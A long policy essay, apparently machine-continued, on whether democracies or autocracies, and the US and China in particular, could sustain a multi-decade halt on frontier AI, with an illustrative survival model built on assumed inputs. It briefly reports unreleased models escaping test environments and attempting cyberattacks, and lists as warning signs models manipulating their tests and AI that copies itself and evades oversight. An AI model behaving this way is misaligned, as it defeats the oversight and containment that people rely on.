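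The test-ban treaty is not in force, but its organisation already runs a worldwide network of sensors. The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time. But it can reliably detect only explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and the American accusation concerned smaller ones. If the accusation is true, a party-based autocracy, by then under an increasingly dominant leader, secretly broke its promise and avoided public accusation by other governments for more than five years. If it is false, an elected government distrusted a closed one enough to treat a few faint tremors as proof.

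President Trump had already threatened to end the American halt. On 30 October 2025, he wrote on social media that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin, whose parliament had revoked Russia's ratification of the treaty in 2023, told officials to draw up proposals for a possible Russian test. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* lists the American threat and the accusation against China among the obstacles to a new agreement between the nuclear powers. The United States had still not carried out an explosive test when DiNanno spoke in Geneva, three months after Trump's order.

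Trump made the American threat publicly, so other governments had time to prepare. The accusation against China is much harder to settle. The test-ban treaty would let members send inspectors to China's Lop Nur test site to look for evidence of an explosion, but only once the treaty is in force. By not ratifying it, the United States has helped prevent inspections that might show whether China is cheating. If the two countries observed a halt on AI without ratifying it, they could likewise be unable to inspect a suspicious data centre.

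## Estimating how long a halt would survive

No government has agreed to a halt on frontier AI, so nobody can measure how long governments keep one. A small model can still show which risks matter most, and how wrong a guess would have to be to change whether democracies or autocracies look more reliable. The inputs to the model below are assumed values, chosen for illustration.

### Three inputs

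The model uses three numbers for each country. λ (lambda) is the average number of times per year that a new leader or governing party takes over, so a λ of 0.20 means one turnover every five years on average. p is the chance that a turnover ends the country's compliance. u is the chance in any year that a sitting government quits or cheats.

If new governments arrive at a rate of λ a year and a share p of them stop complying, turnover ends compliance at a rate of λp a year. Adding u gives the total yearly risk. If that risk never changes, the chance that the country is still complying after T years is

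exp(−(λp + u)T)

where exp is the exponential function. The result is almost the same as multiplying the yearly chances together. For example, a country with a total risk of 2.1 per cent has a 97.9 per cent chance of getting through each year, and 0.979 multiplied by itself thirty times is about 0.53.

| | λ | p | u | Total yearly risk | Still complying after 30 years | Ended by a new government | Ended by a sitting government |
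|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.005 | 2.1% | 53% | 36% | 11% |
| Personalist autocracy | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.015 | 3.0% | 41% | 30% | 30% |
| Party-based autocracy | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 1.5% | 64% | 12% | 24% |

(The middle row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

These inputs include some of the claims made by each side of the debate. Over thirty years, the democracy changes government six times, but each change poses a fairly low risk to the halt. The personalist autocracy changes ruler only about twice, but a successor is much more likely to drop the promise, and a sitting ruler is more likely to cheat. The party-based autocracy changes leader three times, and each successor comes from the same party.

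The last two columns matter because a new elected government would probably leave the halt openly, whereas a sitting ruler might cheat in secret. In the model, compliance ends when the cheating starts, but other governments might not find out for years if the yearly chance of exposure is low.

The formula assumes that changes of government happen at random, but American elections are held on fixed dates. This makes little difference. A democracy with exactly six changes of government, each with an 8 per cent chance of ending the halt, would have a 52 per cent chance of keeping it in place for thirty years.

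### How much elections matter

In this example, the democracy changes government more than three times as often as the personalist autocracy but still does better at keeping the halt. The two tie when the democracy's p reaches 0.125, because 0.20 × 0.125 + 0.005 = 0.030. The risk that elections add is their frequency multiplied by how dangerous each one is, so frequent elections alone don't make a democracy worse at keeping a halt.

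The result is very sensitive to p. If p for the democracy were below 0.05, the democracy would be more reliable than the party-based autocracy too. If it were 0.25, the same as for the personalist autocracy, the democracy's halt would have only a 19 per cent chance of lasting thirty years.

The right value of p also depends on what counts as a turnover. Suppose half of a democracy's changes of leader bring in a new supporting coalition and each have a 15 per cent chance of ending the halt, while the other half each have a 1 per cent chance. The average is 8 per cent, as in the table. Someone who counted only the changes of coalition would have to use a λ of 0.10 and a p of 0.15.

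Researchers could measure λ either way. *Measuring change in source of leader support* (Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura, 2016) introduced a dataset that identifies which new leaders rely on different social groups from their predecessors. It covers 2,412 leaders in 169 countries from 1919 to 2008 (Rice University, *New data provides insight into foreign-policy changes during leadership transition*, 2016). A version described in QoG's *Number of SOLS changes in the year* leaves out minor changes, and new coalitions that held power for 30 days or less. For each kind of regime, dividing the number of changes by the number of years would give λ.

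In the model, about three-quarters of the democracy's risk comes from turnover. Halving p would raise its chance of keeping the halt for thirty years from 53 to 68 per cent, while halving u would raise it only to 57. For the personalist autocracy, half of the risk comes from the sitting ruler. If inspections deterred two-thirds of the quitting and cheating by sitting governments in both countries, the autocracy's chance would rise to 55 per cent and the democracy's to 59, closing most of the gap between them.

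### Two governments that must both comply

A halt that depends on two countries ends when either one stops complying. If their decisions are independent, the chance that both keep complying is the product of their separate chances.

| | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | Year by which failure is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy alone | 81% | 66% | 53% | 33 |
| Democracy and personalist autocracy | 60% | 36% | 22% | 14 |
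| Democracy and party-based autocracy | 70% | 49% | 34% | 19 |

Two partners that each look fairly reliable can therefore be unreliable as a pair. For the pair to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting thirty years, its combined risk would have to be about 0.35 per cent a year, roughly a tenth of the combined risk of the democracy and the party-based autocracy in this example.

The exits are not independent, however, if one triggers another. Suppose the democracy and the personalist autocracy would each leave as soon as the other did. The halt would still have a 22 per cent chance of lasting thirty years, because the first exit ends it whether or not a second follows. But the democracy's chance of still complying after thirty years would fall from 53 to 22 per cent, because it would leave whenever the autocracy did.

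This can mislead anyone estimating p and u from past agreements. If each country's record includes exits made in response to the other's, each will appear to have a 22 per cent chance of staying in. Multiplying those figures gives 5 per cent, which is far too low because it counts every exit twice. The estimates should cover only what a government would do while its partner was still complying.

Governments may also react before anyone leaves. If an American candidate who opposed the halt led the polls, a foreign ruler might start a secret programme in case the candidate won. If such fears doubled the personalist autocracy's yearly risk in half of the thirty years, the pair's chance of lasting would fall from 22 to 14 per cent.

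Shared causes work in the other direction, raising the estimate. For instance, a country outside the halt might catch up, prompting both members to leave at once. If events like this accounted for one percentage point of each member's yearly risk, the pair's chance of keeping the halt would be 29 per cent instead of 22, because multiplying the members' separate chances counts the shared risk twice.

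How the two countries' decisions are related can matter as much as how reliable each one is. If the democracy has a 53 per cent chance of lasting thirty years and the party-based autocracy 64, the chance that both last could be anywhere from 17 to 53 per cent. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that states were more likely to leave an international organisation after important members had left, which is some evidence that exits are related. But their study doesn't show how strong the connection would be between two rivals under a halt.

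### A different kind of state in year thirty

So far the model holds each country's regime type fixed for thirty years, but many countries will change type in that time. In the data of Geddes and colleagues, the median autocratic regime lasted 14 years. The median was eight years for personalist and military regimes taken together and close to 23 for party-based regimes. According to an article in Good Authority, a ruling party's elite has reason to work together to keep the party in office, whereas a personalist ruler's narrow base of support makes the ruler's position more lucrative but less secure.

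The eight-year median covers personalist and military regimes together, and personalist regimes alone probably last somewhat longer. About 13 per cent of military regimes collapse each year, so half are gone within about five years, which lowers the joint median. Still, a median of eight years implies a collapse rate of about 9 per cent a year. Geddes and colleagues found that personalist rulers lose power about as often as their regimes fall, so the model's λ of 0.06 may be too low. Raising it to 0.09 lowers the personalist autocracy's chance of keeping a halt for thirty years from 41 to 32 per cent.

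Democracies seem to last longer, though they have been eroding. According to Nord and colleagues, their number fell from a peak of 95 in 2016 to 87 in 2025, a net loss of about 1 per cent a year. The rate of breakdown must have been somewhat higher, because new democracies replaced some of those lost. The number of liberal democracies fell further, from 45 in 2009 to 31.

Once a democracy starts to decline, the decline often continues. Nord and colleagues list 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, of which 28 were democracies when the decline began. Democracy has already broken down in 15 of the 28, and most of the other 13 are at an early stage of decline. Hungary was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán's party took power in 2010, and it had become an electoral autocracy by 2018. The same party governed throughout, so a count of turnovers of power would miss the change.

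Adding regime change to the model requires two more inputs, the yearly rate r at which regimes change and the chance q that such a change ends compliance. The total yearly risk becomes λp + u + rq. Recent history suggests an r of about 0.01 for democracies, and a median regime lifespan of 23 years implies about 0.03 for party-based autocracies. The personalist autocracy needs no extra term because its regime usually falls with its ruler, which λ already covers.

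| | Without change of regime | If half of regime changes end the halt (q = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 53% | 46% |
| Party-based autocracy | 64% | 41% |
| Both together | 34% | 19% |

The party-based autocracy now does worse than the democracy. It does better only if q is below 0.3. But a party that has governed for many decades may be much less likely to fall than the median suggests, and it would then keep its advantage at a higher q.

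Nobody knows what q would be. Boris Yeltsin's Russia kept the ABM Treaty after the Soviet Union collapsed, while Iran's revolutionaries left the shah's alliance within weeks. The way a regime falls could matter. In data from Geddes and colleagues, coups, uprisings or other force ended more than 80 per cent of the personalist regimes that fell. During a violent collapse, it might be unclear who controlled the country's data centres, and inspectors might have to leave.

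A regime can also change type without falling. Geddes and colleagues describe personalist and party-based rule as a continuum, and place Egypt and Tunisia before 2011 close to the cut-off between the two. A party leader can move a country towards personalist rule by concentrating power in one person. Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common* gives the example of Xi Jinping, who heads the Chinese state, the military and the Communist Party and has built a cult of personality.

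Outsiders may not agree on when an autocracy has become personalist. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compared six measures of personalism among autocracies. Most correlations between them were only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Measures of whether a country is an autocracy at all were much more closely correlated, at roughly 0.7 to 0.9. Someone who thought an autocracy equally likely to be party-based or personalist could average the original figures of 64 and 41 per cent to get 52 per cent, almost the same as the democracy's figure.

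### Which inputs rest on evidence

Turnover is the easiest input to check. Since Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, the United States has changed presidents ten times, or 0.17 times a year, and the presidency has changed parties eight times, or 0.14 times a year. Both rates are a little below the 0.20 in the example.

The alliance studies help compare p between regimes but don't provide values for it. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel found that new coalitions were associated with broken alliances only in non-democracies, which supports giving the democracy a lower p than autocracies as a group. The large gap between the personalist autocracy's 0.25 and the party-based autocracy's 0.05 comes from arguments about who can restrain a successor, and from a few cases.

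The American record also leaves p very uncertain, since it is compatible with values well above and well below 0.125, the point at which the democracy and the personalist autocracy tie. The halt on nuclear testing has survived six changes of party since 1992. The chance of this would be 61 per cent if p were 0.08, 18 per cent if p were 0.25, and about 5 per cent if p were 0.39. But the Iran deal and the first American membership of the Paris Agreement both ended under the first president from the other party, which suggests that p can be high for a contested commitment.

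The evidence on u is mostly about how regimes compare, and the levels of u in the model are guesses. The threefold gap between the personalist autocracy and the democracy is close to Way and Weeks's estimate for starting nuclear weapons programmes, but many of those programmes broke no promise. The same research gives little reason to set the party-based autocracy's u above the democracy's. Setting them equal would raise the party-based autocracy's chance of keeping the halt for thirty years, leaving aside changes of regime, from 64 to 74 per cent. However, the Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason to keep its u higher.

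The assumption that u stays the same for thirty years is also a guess, and probably optimistic. As methods improve, cheating takes fewer chips and becomes easier to hide. If u doubled every ten years and regimes did not change, the chance of keeping the halt for thirty years would fall from 53 to 44 per cent for the democracy and from 41 to 22 per cent for the personalist autocracy.

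## The United States and China as parties to a halt

A halt would collapse if either the United States or China left it, and neither fits neatly into the categories researchers use. American democracy has weakened quickly, and scholars disagree about how far China has moved from party rule to one-man rule.

### Where the two regimes stand

On V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. That was about three times the next-largest fall in any country, and the United States now ranks 51st out of 179. V-Dem now classes it as an electoral democracy. Nord and colleagues find that its level of democracy is back to where it was in 1965. In their data, American elections have hardly changed, but Congress's constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025, to their lowest level in over a hundred years.

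American voters can still elect a president who opposes a halt, and Congress has become less able to stop that president from withdrawing from it. This combination is bad for a halt, although Congress might recover some of its influence when the opposing party controls it.

V-Dem classes China as a closed autocracy and gives it one of the lowest scores in the world. This classification doesn't show whether anyone inside the Communist Party can restrain its leader, which matters more for a halt than the label does.

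### American reversals on AI

On 30 October 2023, Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The order did not prohibit any training, and its threshold was a hundred times the limit in the draft halt. The 2024 Republican platform nevertheless promised to repeal it. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three days later, Trump told agencies to review what they had done under the order and undo anything that stood in the way of American dominance in AI.

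The order cost companies little, so party politics and a general dislike of regulation probably explain its repeal better than any burden it imposed. A halt would cost companies far more. But Biden issued the order without Congress, so it was as easy to cancel as his predecessors' executive commitments on Iran and the climate.

By contrast, Trump's administration kept the basic policy of the export controls on advanced chips that Biden's had introduced against China in October 2022, though it repeatedly changed the details. In April 2025 it blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, in July it said it would allow them, and in December it agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence in November 2026, when the Commerce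 Department tightened the rules again and restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips in other countries.

The chip controls probably outlasted Biden because Democrats and Republicans both want to slow China's AI. A halt would also have to slow American AI, and no policy that does so has yet survived a change of president. The changes to the chip rules also show that American policy can change direction several times under one president, which is easy to overlook when the focus is on elections.

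In September 2026, the main American debate about AI policy turned to whether companies should slow down. Goldstein and Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes how the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slower pace after unreleased models broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Trump disagreed, telling reporters that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

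Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for AI development to slow down, whereas people who worry about elections usually expect companies to lobby a cautious government to let them go faster. If the largest developers supported a halt, a new president would have less to gain by ending it. But slowing down is much less than stopping, and Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks the companies' concern is genuine but that it is reasonable to ask whether it also serves their competitive interests. Companies also change their leaders and their minds, so a firm that wanted limits while it was ahead might want them lifted ten years later. Chipmakers and newcomers to the industry might never have wanted limits.

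### What American voters want

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults from late September 2026. Sixty-four per cent, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, said AI was developing too fast in the United States, and 8 per cent said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

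These numbers are encouraging for supporters of a halt, since the usual argument against one is that China would win. A Republican who campaigned to end a halt would also probably be at odds with many Republican voters. But the margin of error is 2.9 percentage points for the whole sample and larger for each party, so the Republican majority is uncertain. The pollsters also asked about the speed of AI development, not about stopping it. Most adults wanted the government to give high priority to economic growth, and about half wanted the same for innovation. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want safety tests and job protection but still expect better medical models next year.

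Voters can also support a halt without choosing candidates based on it. In the early 1980s about seven in ten Americans favoured a mutual freeze on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, and in 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution calling for one. Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze, but in 1984 he won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Public fear of nuclear war may still have nudged Reagan towards the arms talks of his second term.

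Opinion on AI has not yet divided along party lines. In the AP-NORC survey, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither. A halt that began under these conditions might avoid becoming one party's cause, but it could just as well become one once a popular president took a side, since in the research on the Paris Agreement a leader's signals of withdrawal influenced the leader's own supporters most.

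A more basic difficulty with relying on this majority for decades is that a successful halt could weaken the public support that produced it. People who say AI is moving too fast are reacting to the pace they see. If a halt worked, they would see no frightening new models, and after ten years many voters would have no adult memory of any.

Even a nearly unanimous vote in Congress may not bind a president. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Public opinion would make it riskier for a candidate to promise to end a halt and might deter an undecided president, but it seems unlikely to stop a determined one. Trump cannot be elected again, so a halt he signed in 2027 would pass to a new president in January 2029.

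### How personal Xi's rule has become

After Mao Zedong died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues tried to prevent another dictator like him by introducing fixed terms, retirement ages and collective leadership. Susan Shirk argued in *China in Xi's "New Era"* (2018) that Xi Jinping has reversed these changes and brought back one-man rule. In Shirk's account, the communist parties of the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe also moved towards collective leadership before they lost power, and Xi is determined that China's party will not lose power too.

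Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright were more cautious the same year, after China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency. *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman?*, published in Good Authority, concluded that Xi had not crossed the threshold into personalist dictatorship but was getting closer. It used an index with eight components, most of which describe how power is divided between a leader and the ruling party or the security forces. Xi looked personalist on several of them, since officials needed his trust to reach high office and he largely controlled appointments to the party's top committee and the security apparatus. But he had risen through a party that existed long before him, and its officials still needed some competence to advance. Unlike Vladimir Putin, he also had no armed force loyal to him alone.

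In 2022 Xi took a third term as party leader and filled the seven-member Standing Committee, the party's highest body, with allies. By January 2026 the authorities had removed or begun investigating five of the six officers whom the party had named to its Central Military Commission in 2022. A leader who can do that faces few constraints from his generals. But Xi had approved those officers himself, so the purges also suggest that he does not trust even the people he picks.

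*China's 'Historical Resolution' celebrating Xi Jinping* (Jadeja 2022) uses a different V-Dem index, which measures how far a government portrays its leader as having extraordinary abilities. In 2017, China's score approached its level under Mao. But propaganda is an imperfect guide to power, because a leader can have a cult of personality and still need his colleagues' consent. Since published measures of personalism agree poorly with one another, the safest description is that China still has the institutions of a party-based autocracy but has become much more personalist in how it makes decisions.

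In the illustrative model, the party-based autocracy had an advantage over the personalist one partly because colleagues could restrain a leader tempted to cheat on the halt. If Xi decided to authorise a secret training run, it is hard to say which of his colleagues would now object.

### The question of succession

Xi turned 73 in June 2026. A thirty-year halt that began in 2027 would last until he was over 100, so at least one other leader, and probably several, would have to keep it.

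Nobody outside China's leadership knows who would succeed Xi Jinping, and possibly nobody inside it does. Hu Jintao joined the Standing Committee ten years before he became party leader, and Xi joined it five years before, so foreign governments could get to know both men in advance. No younger politician holds a comparable position today. The party is due to choose a new leadership in the autumn of 2027, and Xi may take a fourth term.

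Frantz and colleagues expect personal rule to lengthen Xi's time in office but make the regime less likely to survive his departure. Other research has found that regimes usually survive when a dictator dies in office, so a struggle inside the party is a more realistic danger than collapse. Mao's chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, arrested Mao's widow and her closest allies within a month of Mao's death, and within little more than two years Deng had pushed Hua aside. American negotiators could get a promise from Xi, and even from his heir, and still end up dealing with someone else.

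The party has also kept some policies for decades. In 1964, after its first nuclear test, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and every leader from Mao to Xi has repeated that promise. It has constrained them little in practice, because China has never come close to losing a major war and outsiders cannot verify the promise. But if a halt became part of the party's official doctrine in the same way, a successor could find it awkward to disown.

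### What Beijing controls and what outsiders can see

The Chinese government could enforce a halt on its companies faster than the American government could. In November 2020, regulators stopped what would have been the largest share sale in history, by the financial company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised the regulators. Since 2023, companies have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public. An AI company that disliked a halt could not finance an opposition candidate or expect much help from the courts. It also could not easily refuse if officials told it to keep working in secret.

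Beijing's control is looser in practice than it looks, however. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which the Montreal Protocol had banned worldwide since 2010, had been rising for about five years. Measurements from South Korea and Japan helped trace about half or more of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell sharply. Nobody has shown that its leaders knew beforehand. Local officials could undermine a halt in a similar way by protecting a profitable data centre.

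The CFC case is fairly reassuring about Beijing's willingness to act once caught, but less so about detection. The gas drifted across borders to foreign instruments and still went unnoticed for years, and a training run emits nothing so distinctive.

Outsiders currently learn much about Chinese AI because companies such as DeepSeek publish technical papers and let anyone download their models. These companies publish voluntarily, and would have no reason to publish work that a halt had made illegal. Outsiders know much less about the Chinese armed forces. In 2021, researchers in California used commercial satellite photographs to find about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, which the government had never announced.

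### Promises China has made before

China's record in arms control is mixed. It helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. In the mid-1990s a state-owned Chinese company sold Pakistan magnets for uranium centrifuges, although the treaty restricts such help. Under American pressure, China promised in 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities closed to international inspectors, and its nuclear exports became much less of a problem. It has also kept its official halt on nuclear testing for thirty years, although American officials allege that it conducted a secret test, which China denies.

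China has generally refused to accept limits on its nuclear arsenal, arguing that the United States and Russia have far more weapons and should cut first. This could be an obstacle to an AI halt, because a country that is behind has the most to lose from a freeze. In November 2026 the leaders of China, the United States and Russia pledged talks on nuclear risks, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that their declaration contained no new arms-control agreement.

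Two promises outside nuclear policy are closer to a halt in other ways. In September 2015, Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal companies' secrets online for commercial gain, a practice that was profitable and easy to hide. Security companies saw fewer Chinese attacks for a time, but by the end of 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, which China denied. Xi led China throughout, but relations had changed because the United States had begun a trade war, and China had less to gain from keeping its word.

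The other promise was in the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, in which China promised to leave Hong Kong's economic system, freedoms and way of life unchanged for the fifty years to 2047. It largely did so under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao. In 2017, under Xi, a foreign ministry spokesman said the declaration no longer had any practical significance. In 2020 Beijing imposed a security law that ended most organised opposition in the city, and the next year Britain declared that China was in continuing breach of the declaration. China says it has kept its promises and that Hong Kong is an internal matter.

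Hong Kong is probably the best single test of whether China's ruling party can keep a promise for decades. The party respected the autonomy it had promised Hong Kong for about twenty years, then broke the promise without a change of regime or a withdrawal from the agreement. By then China had a different leader, and the balance of power had shifted so that Britain could do little to punish a breach. The United States could do far more if China broke a halt, but Hong Kong is still evidence against the view that a ruling party's long time horizon makes its commitments safe.

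### What the two leaders agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It did not say what would count as an incident. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the meeting produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts saw value in the new working groups. Neither side accepted any limit on what it could build. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported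 that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, insisted that the talks must not "drift toward global governance".

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how this would work. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism.

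In public, Xi sounded keener on limits than Trump did. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi said in Washington that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", while Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". In Shenzhen, Xi asked for coordination on safety, and Trump said he opposed global rules that could stifle the technology. They are due to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

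Xi's calls for international limits on AI are weak evidence that China would be the more dependable party to a halt. American companies lead in AI and have better chips, so limits would hold back the United States more, at least at first. While Trump refuses limits, Xi can call for them without giving anything up. His calls would be better evidence if he had offered a concession that China would find hard to make, such as allowing inspections of its data centres.

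The promise on military decisions has the same weakness. Neither army is likely to want a machine that can start a major war without human approval, so each leader promised to avoid something he probably already wanted to avoid. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower version, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new statement is broader, which suggests that an idea can survive a change of American president when it requires very little of either country.

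The dialogue was more fragile. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but announced no second round before Biden left office, and Trump's administration had to begin again. Communication channels can also fail when governments most need them. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Chinese defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. Some people have likened the new AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). That Washington-Moscow line has lasted since 1963, probably because it benefits both sides without limiting either.

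### Who doubts whom

Many people in China doubt that the United States would keep its word. In 2023 China's foreign ministry published a long complaint about American power that listed treaties and international bodies Washington had abandoned. Before the September summit, according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators argued that Trump had asked for AI talks because he feared China was winning, and predicted that the United States would tighten controls on Chinese AI whatever happened. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the United States tightened its chip controls. But an analysis from Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was less sceptical and called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

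Chinese doubts concern America's motives as much as its elections. An official in Beijing who thinks Washington wants to keep China permanently behind will expect any American president to leave a halt once it stops serving that purpose. A Senate vote or a long notice period would do little to reassure him. Some Americans who favour a halt in principle worry instead about whether any administration could bind the next one, even by treaty, and whether American intelligence agencies would obey a ban if they thought China was breaking it.

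Americans who expect Beijing to cheat usually begin with the difference in openness between the two countries. They add that China could gain from a halt without breaking it. It could spend ten years building chip factories while the best American models stopped improving, then leave the agreement almost level with the United States and win the race. Bessent took a similar position in November, when he said that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Negotiators could answer part of the objection by limiting chip production too, but China is building its own chip industry to escape American pressure and would be reluctant to stop halfway.

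Wagman argues that the two countries can cooperate even though neither will trust the other, because neither gains from losing control of an AI that copies itself, evades oversight or helps someone build a biological weapon. Wagman would have the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. These signs might include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research or models getting better at manipulating their tests. When they appeared, both countries would slow or pause specified work before anyone reached the dangerous capability. Perfect verification is impossible, Wagman says, so the aim should be to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the rational choice.

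The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on how much a government could gain from it. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats successfully and loses L if others catch it in time, which happens with probability q. It does better by complying if q is greater than G/(G + L). If the gain and the loss are equal, the chance of detection has to be above 50 per cent. If the gain is nine times the loss, it has to be above 90 per cent. The gain from superintelligence could be enormous, and other countries have limited means of punishing a nuclear power. Wagman's approach therefore works best if leaders believe that nobody could control a superintelligence, because they would then expect G to be small or negative.

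Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that evaluates countries' defences against money laundering and publicly lists those that do badly. Its experience with the United States is a warning for a halt on AI. In 2016 its evaluators gave the country their lowest rating for letting companies hide who owns them, but did not list it. Congress later passed a law requiring companies to report their owners. In March 2025, about a year after the reporting began, the Treasury exempted all American companies. Better detection would have made no difference, because a new administration openly stopped applying a law it disliked.

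A pact designed to work without trust therefore addresses American fears about China better than Chinese fears about the United States. Wagman's warning signs would help somewhat, since an agreement that required little until they appeared would give a new president less reason to leave. But both governments would then have to agree, perhaps twenty years after signing, that the signs had appeared and that it was time to stop, and whichever was ahead would have the strongest reason to disagree.

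Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development, and use that threat to win an agreement that slows both countries. If the threat worked, Chinese leaders would have a reason to sign even if they did not fear superintelligence. Chip controls are one obvious way to throttle China's development, and Washington showed that it is willing to use them when it tightened them in November 2026.

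But this bargain requires China to trust the United States to slow down its own companies and not to throttle Chinese ones as long as China complies. Iran made a similar bargain in 2015 and lost its relief from American sanctions while still complying. The threat also weakens with time. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to build their own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. If that industry caught up during a thirty-year halt, the United States would lose much of the leverage that had brought China into the agreement.
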